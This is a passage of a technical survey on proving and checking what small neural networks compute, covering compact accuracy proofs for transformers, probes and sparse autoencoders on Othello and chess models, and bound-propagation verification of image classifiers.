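The averaging trick shows that part of the loss is avoidable. Suppose the program needs the lowest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but trying every combination of x, y and z would take too long. Adding the lowest f to the lowest g gives a sound lower bound, but it may be too low because the two minima can occur at different values of y. (Interval analysis loses precision in the same way when it ignores that two brackets contain the same variable.) If g depends mainly on y, the program can average g over z, add this average to f before minimising, and minimise only the small remainder separately. This doubles the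 proven accuracy with almost no extra work.

The bound also depends partly on how well the explanation fits the network. With the same proof strategy, the bound tended to be higher for networks whose attention table was closer to a single pattern. The bound therefore measures how faithful the explanation is, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation.

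Gross and colleagues call the most stubborn problem *structureless noise*. The attention table is a product of four matrices, each a simple pattern plus small, irregular errors. When a program multiplies the matrices, these errors mostly cancel. A shorter proof skips the multiplication and uses only the sizes of the errors, so it must assume that they all add up in the most harmful direction. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but the worst case is 1, and the gap widens with each additional matrix. In these networks, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the accuracy bound became trivial. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such noise cancels, and suggest that future work might settle for estimates of typical behaviour.

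The proofs are a poor way to find out how accurate a network is. Testing 1,000 random inputs would usually give the accuracy to within about 0.1 percentage points, much closer than the cubic bound. But the sample can't provide certainty, or any evidence about whether the explanation is right.

### Longer inputs and larger vocabularies

Enumeration soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. For the largest of 20 numbers, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues put at 2⁷⁰ times the cost of training GPT-3. The cubic proof still ran in under two minutes. They trained another 604 networks to test this:

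| Numbers in the input | Vocabulary | Operations, every input | Operations, cubic proof | Accuracy proved by cubic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% |
| 10 | 64 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹ | 88.2% |
| 20 | 64 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |

The number of operations in the cubic proof grows roughly as v³k², so doubling the vocabulary size v multiplies it by eight, and doubling the input length k multiplies it by four. Even for 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, this is only about 10¹⁸ operations, a tiny fraction of the compute used to train GPT-3. A large vocabulary and a long input therefore do not by themselves rule out a proof over every prompt.

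This argument is hard to extend to other networks. It reduces any input to three tokens, which works because this network has a single attention layer that treats each token separately. With a second layer, each token's contribution would depend on the tokens around it. The task is also unusually well suited to this reduction, because the largest of 20 numbers stays the same when most of the others change. In ordinary text, a single word such as "not" can change the meaning of a whole passage.

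### When the proof fails

Two follow-up papers apply compact proofs to networks with ReLU units. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses the method to choose between rival explanations. The networks it studies have one hidden layer and are not transformers. They take two rearrangements of five objects and predict the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Earlier papers gave two different accounts of how such networks work.

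Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation and used it to construct a proof. From the trained weights, their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. This network is so symmetrical that the right answer's score leads by the same amount on every input, so a single run is enough to measure the lead. The program then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones on each input. Wherever that bound is smaller than the lead, the real network must also be right.

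Over 100 trained networks, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It proved that 45 of them were at least 95% accurate. For about half, it proved nothing. Wu and colleagues examined those networks and found that many differed from the explanation; some, for example, lacked units that it requires. The networks had all shown the regularities that the earlier papers described, so without the failed proofs these differences might have gone unnoticed.

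One of the earlier explanations gave a bound of 0% for every network. This doesn't show that the explanation is false, because a better proof might have derived a nonzero bound from it. But the earlier evidence for it was also weak. Its proponents had altered parts of a network and observed the effect on its output, and Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same tests on a network for which the explanation can't hold.

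The other follow-up returns to modular addition. Nanda and colleagues had described what goes into the ReLU layer and what comes out, but not how the units turn one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, answered this for a variant that adds modulo 59. Nearly every unit has one main frequency w and its own phase φ, and its effect on the score of answer c is roughly proportional to

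ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ)

Integrating this over all phases from −π to π gives ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), the formula from the original algorithm. (The variant also multiplies it by a factor that depends on a − b.) The network has only 512 units, but their phases are spread fairly evenly, so the sum over units approximates the integral, with each unit contributing one rectangle to the area under the curve.

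Yip and colleagues could then bound the error of this approximation from the widths of the rectangles, without running any inputs. For their main network, the proven error was between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency. The real error, found by running every input, was 3% to 5%. The bound is not vacuous, but it is at least ten times too large, because the proof assumes that the rectangles' errors all add up, whereas in the real network an overlap in one place partly offsets a gap in another. The bound also covers only one layer's approximation, not the accuracy of the whole network.

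### Doing without a definition of the task

These accuracy proofs require a rule that gives the correct answer for every input. "The largest number" and "the remainder of a + b" can each be written in one line. The rule also helps shorten the proof, because the networks' internal structure mirrors the rule. Gross and colleagues can replace accuracy with another measure, or give some inputs more weight than others, but someone still has to define the measure. For a chat model, nobody can write down the correct reply to every prompt.

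A dataset can replace the rule as the source of right answers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) aims to prove that a language model predicts a given collection of texts well, and the guarantee covers only those texts. Researchers had written every earlier compact proof by hand for one model and one task, so the paper also outlines a general recipe. It starts from a *crosscoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers at once with a single set of features.

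The recipe treats each feature separately and counts any interaction between features as error. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories, the strongest feature made up, on average, only 30% of the total feature input to a ReLU unit. Penalising interactions during the crosscoder's training raised this to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%. The researchers obtained meaningful bounds for single ReLU layers but only vacuous ones for the whole model, because each layer can amplify the error from the previous layer and adds its own. An error that tripled at each of ten layers would grow 59,049-fold.

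Another option is to prove a property that can be stated without defining the task or its correct answers. For example, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* certifies that a circuit agrees with the full network. Such a proof doesn't show whether the network's answers are correct.

### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, now looks for explanations that yield an estimate of accuracy instead of a worst-case bound. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, collects networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as test cases. ARC requires that the estimate be derived from the weights rather than from trying out examples. The estimate should also be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

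The networks that ARC studied the most take in a sequence of numbers one at a time and then give the position of the second-largest. The numbers can be any real numbers, so the inputs can't be listed, unlike those in the rest of this section. The smallest of the three networks ARC describes has 10 parameters and reads two numbers. Its linear regions are wedges of the plane of possible inputs. In two of the wedges, the network effectively compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs. It would be perfect if a₀ and a₁ were equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. The network is therefore wrong only when the two numbers are almost the same. This implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to give an equally accurate estimate.

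The next network has 32 parameters and reads three numbers. ARC considers it more or less fully understood. The third has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden units do. One tracks the largest number before the latest one, and others compare the latest number with a maximum that may leave out one earlier number. ARC used the same idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that reaches 99%. But most of the other 11 units in the trained network are densely connected, and ARC could not use its partial understanding to estimate the network's accuracy adequately. Testing the network on a sample of 10,000 inputs gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and ARC would regard a method that matches sampling here as a major breakthrough.

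The networks that pick the largest of four numbers have about 8,300 parameters, 19 times as many as the AlgZoo network, so a low parameter count does not make a network easy to explain. ARC sets a stricter standard, which the cubic proof would fail, but the AlgZoo network's structure is also harder to explain. It applies the same hidden layer ten times in a row, and the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, whereas the attention head handles all its tokens in one step.

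### Networks written from a specification

Training produced the irregular weights behind most of these difficulties. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) avoided training by having a language model write a program that sets every weight. The language model worked from a plain-language description of the task and a fixed network architecture, without any data. They made 15 networks this way, none of them transformers, and proved 12 exactly correct on every input in a stated set. One of the 12 first needed a correction because the language model had used the wrong value for a constant, which made every date one day off.

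Some of these input sets are too large to enumerate. One network checks the Luhn checksum, which catches mistyped card numbers, on all 10¹⁶ strings of 16 digits. Each digit adds between 0 and 9 to a total, so the total has only 145 possible values. The verification program follows the hidden units' inputs digit by digit, and they too have only 145 possible states, which took 0.1 seconds to check. Here the proof's writer knows the simplifying structure in advance, whereas Nanda and colleagues had to discover it in the weights.

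The proofs also hold for the rounded arithmetic of real hardware, a case Gross and colleagues left to future work. Standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly. If a unit's weights and inputs are whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms in its sum add up to no more than 2²⁴, no rounding occurs in any order of addition. This removes the dependence on order that Szász and colleagues exploited, although some lower-precision hardware modes would bring it back.

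Bhattacharjee and colleagues then generated 30 new specifications and had Claude Opus 5.5 write one network for each. They certified 25 of the first attempts as exact. The other five calculate taxes, and all came within 11 cents of the correct amount at every whole-dollar income tested. The certificates cover only the stated inputs. For example, the network that finds shortest paths is exact up to a distance of 4,096 and reports 4,096 for anything longer. Such networks could be useful where a device can run only neural networks, or as test cases with a known answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program is simpler for a rule that stands alone.

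## Othello and chess models, where sparse features can be checked

Othello has far too many possible games to run a network on all of them, but the moves of a game determine the board position exactly, and a short program can compute it. The network's input is a list of moves, which resembles text, but the positions those moves produce belong to a factored state space of 64 squares, each empty, black or white. Researchers can therefore compare what they find inside the network with the true variables, which they can't do for a chat model.

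### Othello-GPT

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs change colour, so one move can affect discs placed dozens of moves earlier.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. It has eight layers, a vocabulary of 60 tokens (one for each playable square) and 512 activations per token at each layer. Its training data did not describe the board or the rules, or state that C4 is next to B4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games cannot fully explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues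 removed all training games with one of the four possible opening moves and kept those with the other three.

They then looked for the board inside the network using *probes*, which are small classifiers that predict some fact about the input from the network's activations. Here, each probe predicted whether a particular square was empty, black or white. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the 512 activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% error of probes on an untrained network. Adding a ReLU layer to the probes reduced the error to 1.7%, so the board seemed to be present, but in a form that linear probes couldn't read well.

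Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT uses a simpler code, which records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Linear probes for mine, theirs and empty were right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% for black, white and empty. Black discs are "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "theirs" on even-numbered ones, so the code for an untouched black disc changes every turn. To recover the disc's colour, a probe has to combine its owner with whose turn it is. This amounts to multiplying two signals, which a linear probe can't do because it computes a weighted sum. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same linear code even in a single-layer network.

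Information can be present in the activations without the network using it. Nanda and colleagues therefore edited one square of the board encoded in the activations by adding that square's "mine" or "theirs" direction, and then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues had obtained similar results with a more complicated procedure, even for edited boards that no legal game can reach.

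The linear probes use 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) showed that these directions are not independent. Its probe has one vector of 52 numbers for each square, one vector of two numbers for each state, and a single shared rule for combining them. It reaches 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the separate linear probes. The directions for "mine on C3" and "mine on D3" therefore share the vector for "mine", which a plain list of directions doesn't record.

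### How a sparse autoencoder works

To train a probe, someone must already know that there is a board and which variables to look for. Even with that knowledge, the first attempt, which labeled pieces as black or white, gave misleading results. A sparse autoencoder can be trained on the network's activations without any labels.

If x is the list of activations, the *encoder* computes the feature activations f, and the *decoder* computes a reconstruction x̂:

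f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Wₑ and W_d are tables of weights, and bₑ and b_d are lists of constants. Each column of W_d is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖₂ + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ, which pushes most features to zero. Every column of W_d must have length 1, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the feature activations tiny and the columns long. After training, researchers can see which features are active on an input and how strongly.

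A small example has two activations and three features, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, and all constants are zero. Each feature activation is the dot product of x with that feature's direction, or zero if the dot product is negative.

| What is really present | x | Feature activations | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
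| 3d₁ + 2d₂ | (3, 2) | 3, 2, 0 | (3, 2) | 0 |
| 5d₃ | (−3, −4) | 0, 0, 5 | (−3, −4) | 0 |
| 2d₁ + 5d₃ | (−1, −4) | 0, 0, 3.8 | (−2.28, −3.04) | 1.6 |

The first two rows show how three features can fit into two dimensions. In the third row, features with overlapping directions are active together. The autoencoder misses the first feature, even though it is present, and underestimates the third feature.

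The penalty can also lead training to wrongly combine two variables into one feature if they usually occur together. With λ = 0.1 and a separate feature for each variable, the penalty for the first row is 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5. A single feature pointing in the direction of (3, 2) could reconstruct the same x with an activation of √13, or about 3.6, which reduces the penalty to 0.36.

### Scoring features against the real board

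In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders on Othello-GPT and more than 500 on a chess model. The chess model has the same architecture as Othello-GPT, learned from 16 million human games in ordinary chess notation, and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. Some of its features are easy to recognise, such as one that is active when the player to move has a knight on f3 and another that is active when a rook threatens a queen anywhere on the board.

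To score the autoencoders, Karvonen and colleagues listed yes/no properties of the form "this piece is on this square", 768 for chess (8 × 8 × 12) and 128 for Othello (8 × 8 × 2). Both of their scores use F1, which combines *precision* (how often the property holds when the feature is active) with *recall* (how often the feature is active when the property holds). A feature with perfect precision that is active in only half of the positions where the property holds has an F1 of 0.67.

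- *Coverage* takes the single best feature for each property and averages their F1 scores. It is 1 if every property has a feature of its own.
- *Board reconstruction* labels each feature with all the properties that hold at least 95% of the time when it is active. It then predicts the board from the labels of all active features and compares the prediction with the real board in 1,000 new games.

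| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These are the best scores for each method. The autoencoders recover most of the board, but usually not with one feature per square. A feature for a common pattern of five discs can have perfect precision for all five squares and still be inactive in most positions where any one of them is occupied. Enough features like this can together reconstruct the board, even though each scores badly on its own. The penalty probably contributes to this because it favors combinations.

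Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found an error in the software that scores Othello coverage. It ignores empty squares but still divides by all 192 combinations of square and state, so no autoencoder can score above 128/192, or 0.667. If the published score of 0.52 has the same error, the corrected value is about 0.78. The linear probes' score of 0.99 exceeds the limit, so it must come from a different calculation, and the gap between autoencoders and probes in Othello coverage is probably smaller than it looks. The error doesn't affect the reconstruction scores, where autoencoders still fall short of the probes by 0.04 for Othello and 0.13 for chess.

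Othello may also be unusually hard for this method, because a full board has 64 occupied squares and the penalty favors explanations with few active features. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that an Othello model with 128 activations per token sometimes needed nearly 128 active features at once, while a language model with 512 activations typically needed 10 to 20. Ordinary text may suit the method better if only a few of the many possible topics are relevant to any one passage.

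### One coherent board or many local rules

Othello-GPT computes the board differently from a person, although highly accurate probes seem to show that it keeps track of the board in much the same way. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board one move at a time would take one layer per move, and the network has eight layers for up to 60 moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes neurons that apply local rules instead. One of them, which Lin and colleagues found in 2024, implements roughly this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule is often right, but it fails if D4 is empty and the move captured discs along another line.

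The network doesn't always need the full board. Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, starting from about the middle of the game. Few empty squares are left by then, and most may be legal, so a simpler rule could be enough to predict the moves. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions correctly in these late positions, which suggests that it uses both the board and a simpler rule.

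Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a network has a coherent model of the board. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. Someone who picks columns at random without looking at the board will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A better test uses two different sequences of moves that lead to the same position, so the same continuations are legal after both. Vafa and colleagues generated 30 continuations after the first sequence. The network passed only if it gave every move in them a probability above 1% after the second sequence.

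They tested two networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The one trained on random games passed for 98% of positions, and the one trained on human championship games passed for 0%.

The championship network's failures go beyond differences in playing style. Even a perfect predictor of human play could give different probabilities after two routes to the same position, because the order of the opening moves may reveal something about the players. But Vafa and colleagues also replaced some of each network's moves with random legal ones. With 1% of moves replaced, only 66% of the championship network's games remained legal throughout. About 45% of 60-move games would contain at least one replacement at that rate, so most games with a replacement went wrong. With 10% of moves replaced, only 5% of the games remained legal. The network trained on random games stayed at 96% or above in every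 version of this test. The cause of the championship network's failures is unclear, because its training set was both less varied and about 180 times smaller than the other network's.

The results for the network trained on random games answer part of the challenge by showing that many imperfect local rules can together produce a nearly coherent board. The remaining disagreement is partly about definitions. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) use "world model" to mean an internal representation from which the hidden state can be reconstructed. A network can have such a representation and still fail the test with equivalent sequences. For example, when Vafa and colleagues studied a transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan, a linear probe found the current intersection 99% of the time, but the network passed the test for only half of the states.

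Two other replies address the suspicion that the Othello result is peculiar to one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar board features. Chawla and colleagues trained one transformer on both normal Othello and a version with scrambled square names. It learned the same board code for both, but in different orientations. Before rotation, the board directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 (1 would mean identical directions). After the best possible rotation of one set, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions.

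### When a transformer represents variables separately

The moves in an Othello or chess game determine the position, but text usually leaves much of the situation it describes uncertain. A predictor can then at best assign a probability to each possible state, and these probabilities together are called a *belief state*. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers represent belief states. The training data came from small random processes with hidden states, so Bayes' rule gave the correct belief state after every sequence. One process had three hidden states, so each belief state was a point in a triangle, and the possible belief states formed a fractal. The same fractal appeared in a two-dimensional plane of the transformer's 64-dimensional activations. In another process, the transformer distinguished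 belief states that give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones.

The number of probabilities needed to describe a world grows quickly with its number of parts. Five parts with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, whose probabilities take 242 numbers to specify (the last follows from the others). Keeping separate probabilities for each part takes only 5 × 2 = 10 numbers, but loses any connection between the parts. For example, if two hidden coins are equally likely to be both heads or both tails, separate probabilities give 50% heads for each coin and omit the fact that they match.

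Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, therefore asked which form a transformer learns. They ran five hidden processes in parallel and merged their outputs into single tokens from a vocabulary of 432, so the five parts were not visible in the data. Storing separate probabilities for each part loses no information if the parts are *conditionally independent*, which here means that each token updates the belief about every part without making the parts depend on one another. In that case, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations, and the five parts occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces.

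The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This connects the parts because a token is either informative about all five or about none. Using separate probabilities for each part made the predictions worse, but the transformers still learned these probabilities first, within a few hundred training steps. At high noise levels, the transformers later moved to representations with more dimensions.

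*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri et al., 2026) extended this to agents that react to each other's actions. The transformers again represented the belief about each agent separately. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence, the prediction moved about 98% of the way to the one Bayes' rule gives for the edited beliefs. The replacement did not work for every process they tried, and merging several observable actions into one token could break the separation. Text often merges distinctions too, since one sentence can describe many situations, so separate variables may be harder to find in language models than in these experiments. Shai and colleagues, however, expect large models to be under extreme pressure to separate variables, because the joint probabilities could never fit into their activations. All of this work used small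 transformers and artificial data.

Even if the parts were cleanly separated, a sparse autoencoder might not suit them. It is trained to find single directions that are usually inactive, but the belief about a three-state part can lie almost anywhere in a triangle and is rarely inactive. The autoencoder might split one variable into several features, none of which corresponds to a state.

### Measurements that need the true variables

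Coverage shows which variables a dictionary lacks. Without a list of the true variables, researchers rely on indirect measures, such as the number of active features and how well the network still predicts when the reconstruction replaces its activations. These measures can miss differences in quality. Karvonen and colleagues compared dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features that looked equally good by both measures, but the board scores showed the larger ones were better.

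Exact rules also let researchers test methods for detecting errors. When Cao and colleagues let Othello-GPT generate 1,000 complete games by sampling from its predicted probabilities, 11.5% contained an illegal move. They also inserted illegal moves into real games and tried to detect them from the activations alone. A probe trained on labelled examples gave an illegal move a higher score than a legal one 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector without labels, which measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next, reached 68%. Applying it to the features of the best of eight types of autoencoder raised this to 75%, closing less than a third of the gap to the labelled probe.

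The board scores come from samples of games, so unlike the compact proofs for small transformers, they guarantee nothing about other games. They also depend on the list of properties, so a feature that tracks a real property missing from the list adds nothing to the score. Similarly, probes for black and white at first missed most of what Othello-GPT had learned. Karvonen and colleagues describe finding comparable measures for natural language as a significant challenge.

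## Image classifiers and proofs about small pixel changes

A short program can compute the board after any legal sequence of Othello moves, but no known formula identifies the photographs that show a stop sign, which can be near or far, tilted, faded or half hidden. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) consider it often impractical, if not impossible, to write down what an image network should do in general. They note in *The CAISAR Platform* that most verification research has focused on *local robustness* instead.

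### The ball around one photograph

Take a photograph x, a network f that outputs a label, and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The images x′ within distance ε of x form the perturbation ball. Researchers mostly use two measures of distance:

- The *ℓ∞ distance* is the largest change to any single value, so every value in the image may change by up to ε at once.
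- The *ℓ₂ distance* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so one large change can use up the same allowance as many small ones.

A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. On a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), one step between the usual 256 levels is 1/255. Typical ℓ∞ radii are 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255. A proof for a ball of radius 1/255 covers about 3³⁰⁷², or 10¹⁴⁶⁶, images, even if we count only whole steps.

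But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of this size, and the ball leaves out nearly all the images that matter on a road, including almost every other photograph of the same sign. If the camera moves so that a sharp black-and-white edge shifts by one pixel, some values change from 0 to 1, which is 255 times the allowed change.

Local robustness also doesn't require the label to be correct. A network that labels every image "stop sign" is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test photographs that the network labels correctly and for which a tool has proved robustness. This share is a statistic about the test set, and each proof behind it covers only the ball around one photograph. A new photograph taken on the road would need its own proof, and it has no label to check the network's answer against.

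Some of the test problems in VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, use input sets with more physical meaning. The MetaRoom problems cover tiny camera movements, such as 10 micrometres forwards or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Each movement is a single variable, but the tools receive a separate range for each of 5,376 pixel values, so the specification includes images that no camera position could produce. In another set of problems, a second network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit and feeds them to the classifier. Those proofs cover the images the generator produces, which may differ from the slanted digits people write.

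### Pushing a set through a network

For images, the set that abstract interpretation has to enclose is the whole ball. The two-unit network from the Reluplex example is small enough to show how the bounds work:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If y is the absolute value of x and x lies between −1 and 1, then y lies between 0 and 1. The question is whether a method can find that range without trying every x.

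*Interval bound propagation* keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each unit. To find the upper bound of a weighted sum, it uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. For example, if x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 is at most 2 − 0 + 1 = 3. In the absolute-value network, both ReLUs lie between 0 and 1, so the interval for y is [0, 2]. But y can't reach 2, because x would have to be both 1 and −1.

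*Linear bounds* avoid this mistake by keeping x in the formula. Suppose the sum z entering a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of the ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises, so it lies below the straight line that joins its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, and 1 is the true maximum of y.

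For the lower bound, any line λz with λ between 0 and 1 never exceeds the ReLU. If the two units use slopes λ₁ and λ₂, then y ≥ (λ₁ − λ₂)x. Every choice of slopes gives a correct bound, but some bounds are tighter than others. Equal slopes give 0, which is exact, while λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0 give only −1.

CROWN, a widely used method, does this for whole networks. It works backwards from the output, replacing each layer with linear bounds until only the original inputs remain. It then finds the worst point of the ball for the resulting linear formula, which is easy. The variant α-CROWN makes every slope an adjustable number, called α, and improves them all by gradient ascent. DeepPoly, developed separately, also keeps one linear lower bound and one upper bound for each unit.

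A *zonotope*, another shape that tracks shared inputs, represents each unit as a linear formula plus an error term. Here, ReLU(x) becomes x/2 + 1/4 + e₁/4, and ReLU(−x) becomes −x/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4, where e₁ and e₂ are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. The sum is 1/2 + e₁/4 + e₂/4, which again gives the exact range from 0 to 1. But for ReLU(x) alone, the zonotope allows values down to −1/2, while a plain interval gives the correct minimum of 0. Neither shape is always better, so tools often combine several shapes.

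Interval bounds get looser quickly as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with intervals in networks for handwritten digits, to split the work between two graphics processors. The final bounds hardly changed in a two-layer network, but they moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one. All these bounds were sound, but a bound that is hundreds of units too loose is useless for deciding which score is highest.

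### Splitting units instead of pixels

Splitting the input range at zero makes even interval bounds exact for the absolute-value network. If x lies between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is always zero and y lies between 0 and 1. If x lies between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is always zero and y again lies between 0 and 1.

Halving every input range, as tools can for ACAS Xu, would divide the input space of a small colour image into 2³⁰⁷² pieces, or about 10⁹²⁵, so tools for images split on the network's units instead, as Reluplex does. In the small example, splitting on the first unit is the same as cutting the input at zero. In an image network, a unit's sum usually depends on many pixels, so one split can rule out combinations of pixel values that halving a single pixel's range would not.

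An image network can have more units than inputs, but splitting on units is practical for small balls because most units can't change state within such a ball. If the absolute values of a first-layer unit's weights add up to 10, a ball of radius 1/255 can move the unit's sum by at most 10/255, or about 0.04. Only units whose sums are within 0.04 of zero can switch, so the others don't need a split. In deeper layers, the same reasoning uses computed bounds on each unit's sum.

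A split also adds information that can tighten the bounds. In the case where the first unit is active, ReLU(x) becomes x. If the tool still lets x range from −1 to 1, the unit's lower bound is −1, even though this case assumes x ≥ 0. Subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 can't raise the value when x ≥ 0, so x − βx is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1 the bound becomes 0, which is the true minimum in this case. β-CROWN adds such a term for each split and optimises the β values together with the slopes, which avoids solving a separate linear problem for every case.

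*α,β-CROWN*, which combines these methods, has won VNN-COMP every year since 2021. A typical run of a tool of this kind has four steps:

1. Search for a counterexample by changing the image in the direction that most reduces the lead of the correct label.
2. If the search fails, compute linear bounds for the whole ball.
3. If the bounds are too loose, split on a unit and compute bounds for both cases, using the graphics processor to handle many cases at once.
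4. Drop the cases that the bounds settle and keep splitting the rest, until none remain or time runs out.

SuperSimple, an entry in the 2026 competition, deliberately stops after step 2, so its results give some idea of how much splitting contributes. According to Ladner and colleagues, it found almost as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007 compared with 1,182) but proved far fewer properties (544 compared with 1,982). Part of the gap may come from speed, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

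Memory is another limit. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, CROWN needed about 27 gigabytes for a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 units. Once splitting begins, the adjustable slopes take up more memory than anything else, including the network's weights.

The difficulty of a proof also depends on how a network computes its function. The ReluSplitter problems come from a program that rewrites networks, including ACAS Xu and several image networks, so that more of their units can switch while their outputs stay the same. In 2025, nnenum solved all 186 ordinary ACAS Xu problems but only 10.9% of the ReluSplitter set, while α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of that set.

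### What convex relaxations cannot express

The straight-line bounds are an example of a *convex relaxation*, which replaces the bent graph of a ReLU with a convex region around it. For a single unit, the tightest such region is a triangle. The triangle was enough for the absolute value, but it fails for the larger of two numbers:

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

If a and b lie between 0 and 1, the output's true maximum is 1. Since b − a lies between −1 and 1, the upper line gives ReLU(b − a) ≤ (b − a + 1)/2, so the output is at most (a + b + 1)/2. This bound is 1.5 at a = b = 1, where the relaxation allows the ReLU to output 0.5 although its real output is 0.

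*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) studies when a different network for the same function can avoid the problem. Among piecewise linear functions of one input, some convex ones have no ReLU network for which interval bounds are exact on every input range, but more precise relaxations can be exact for a larger class. With several inputs, even the triangle relaxation is not enough, because no ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers has exact triangle bounds on every input box.

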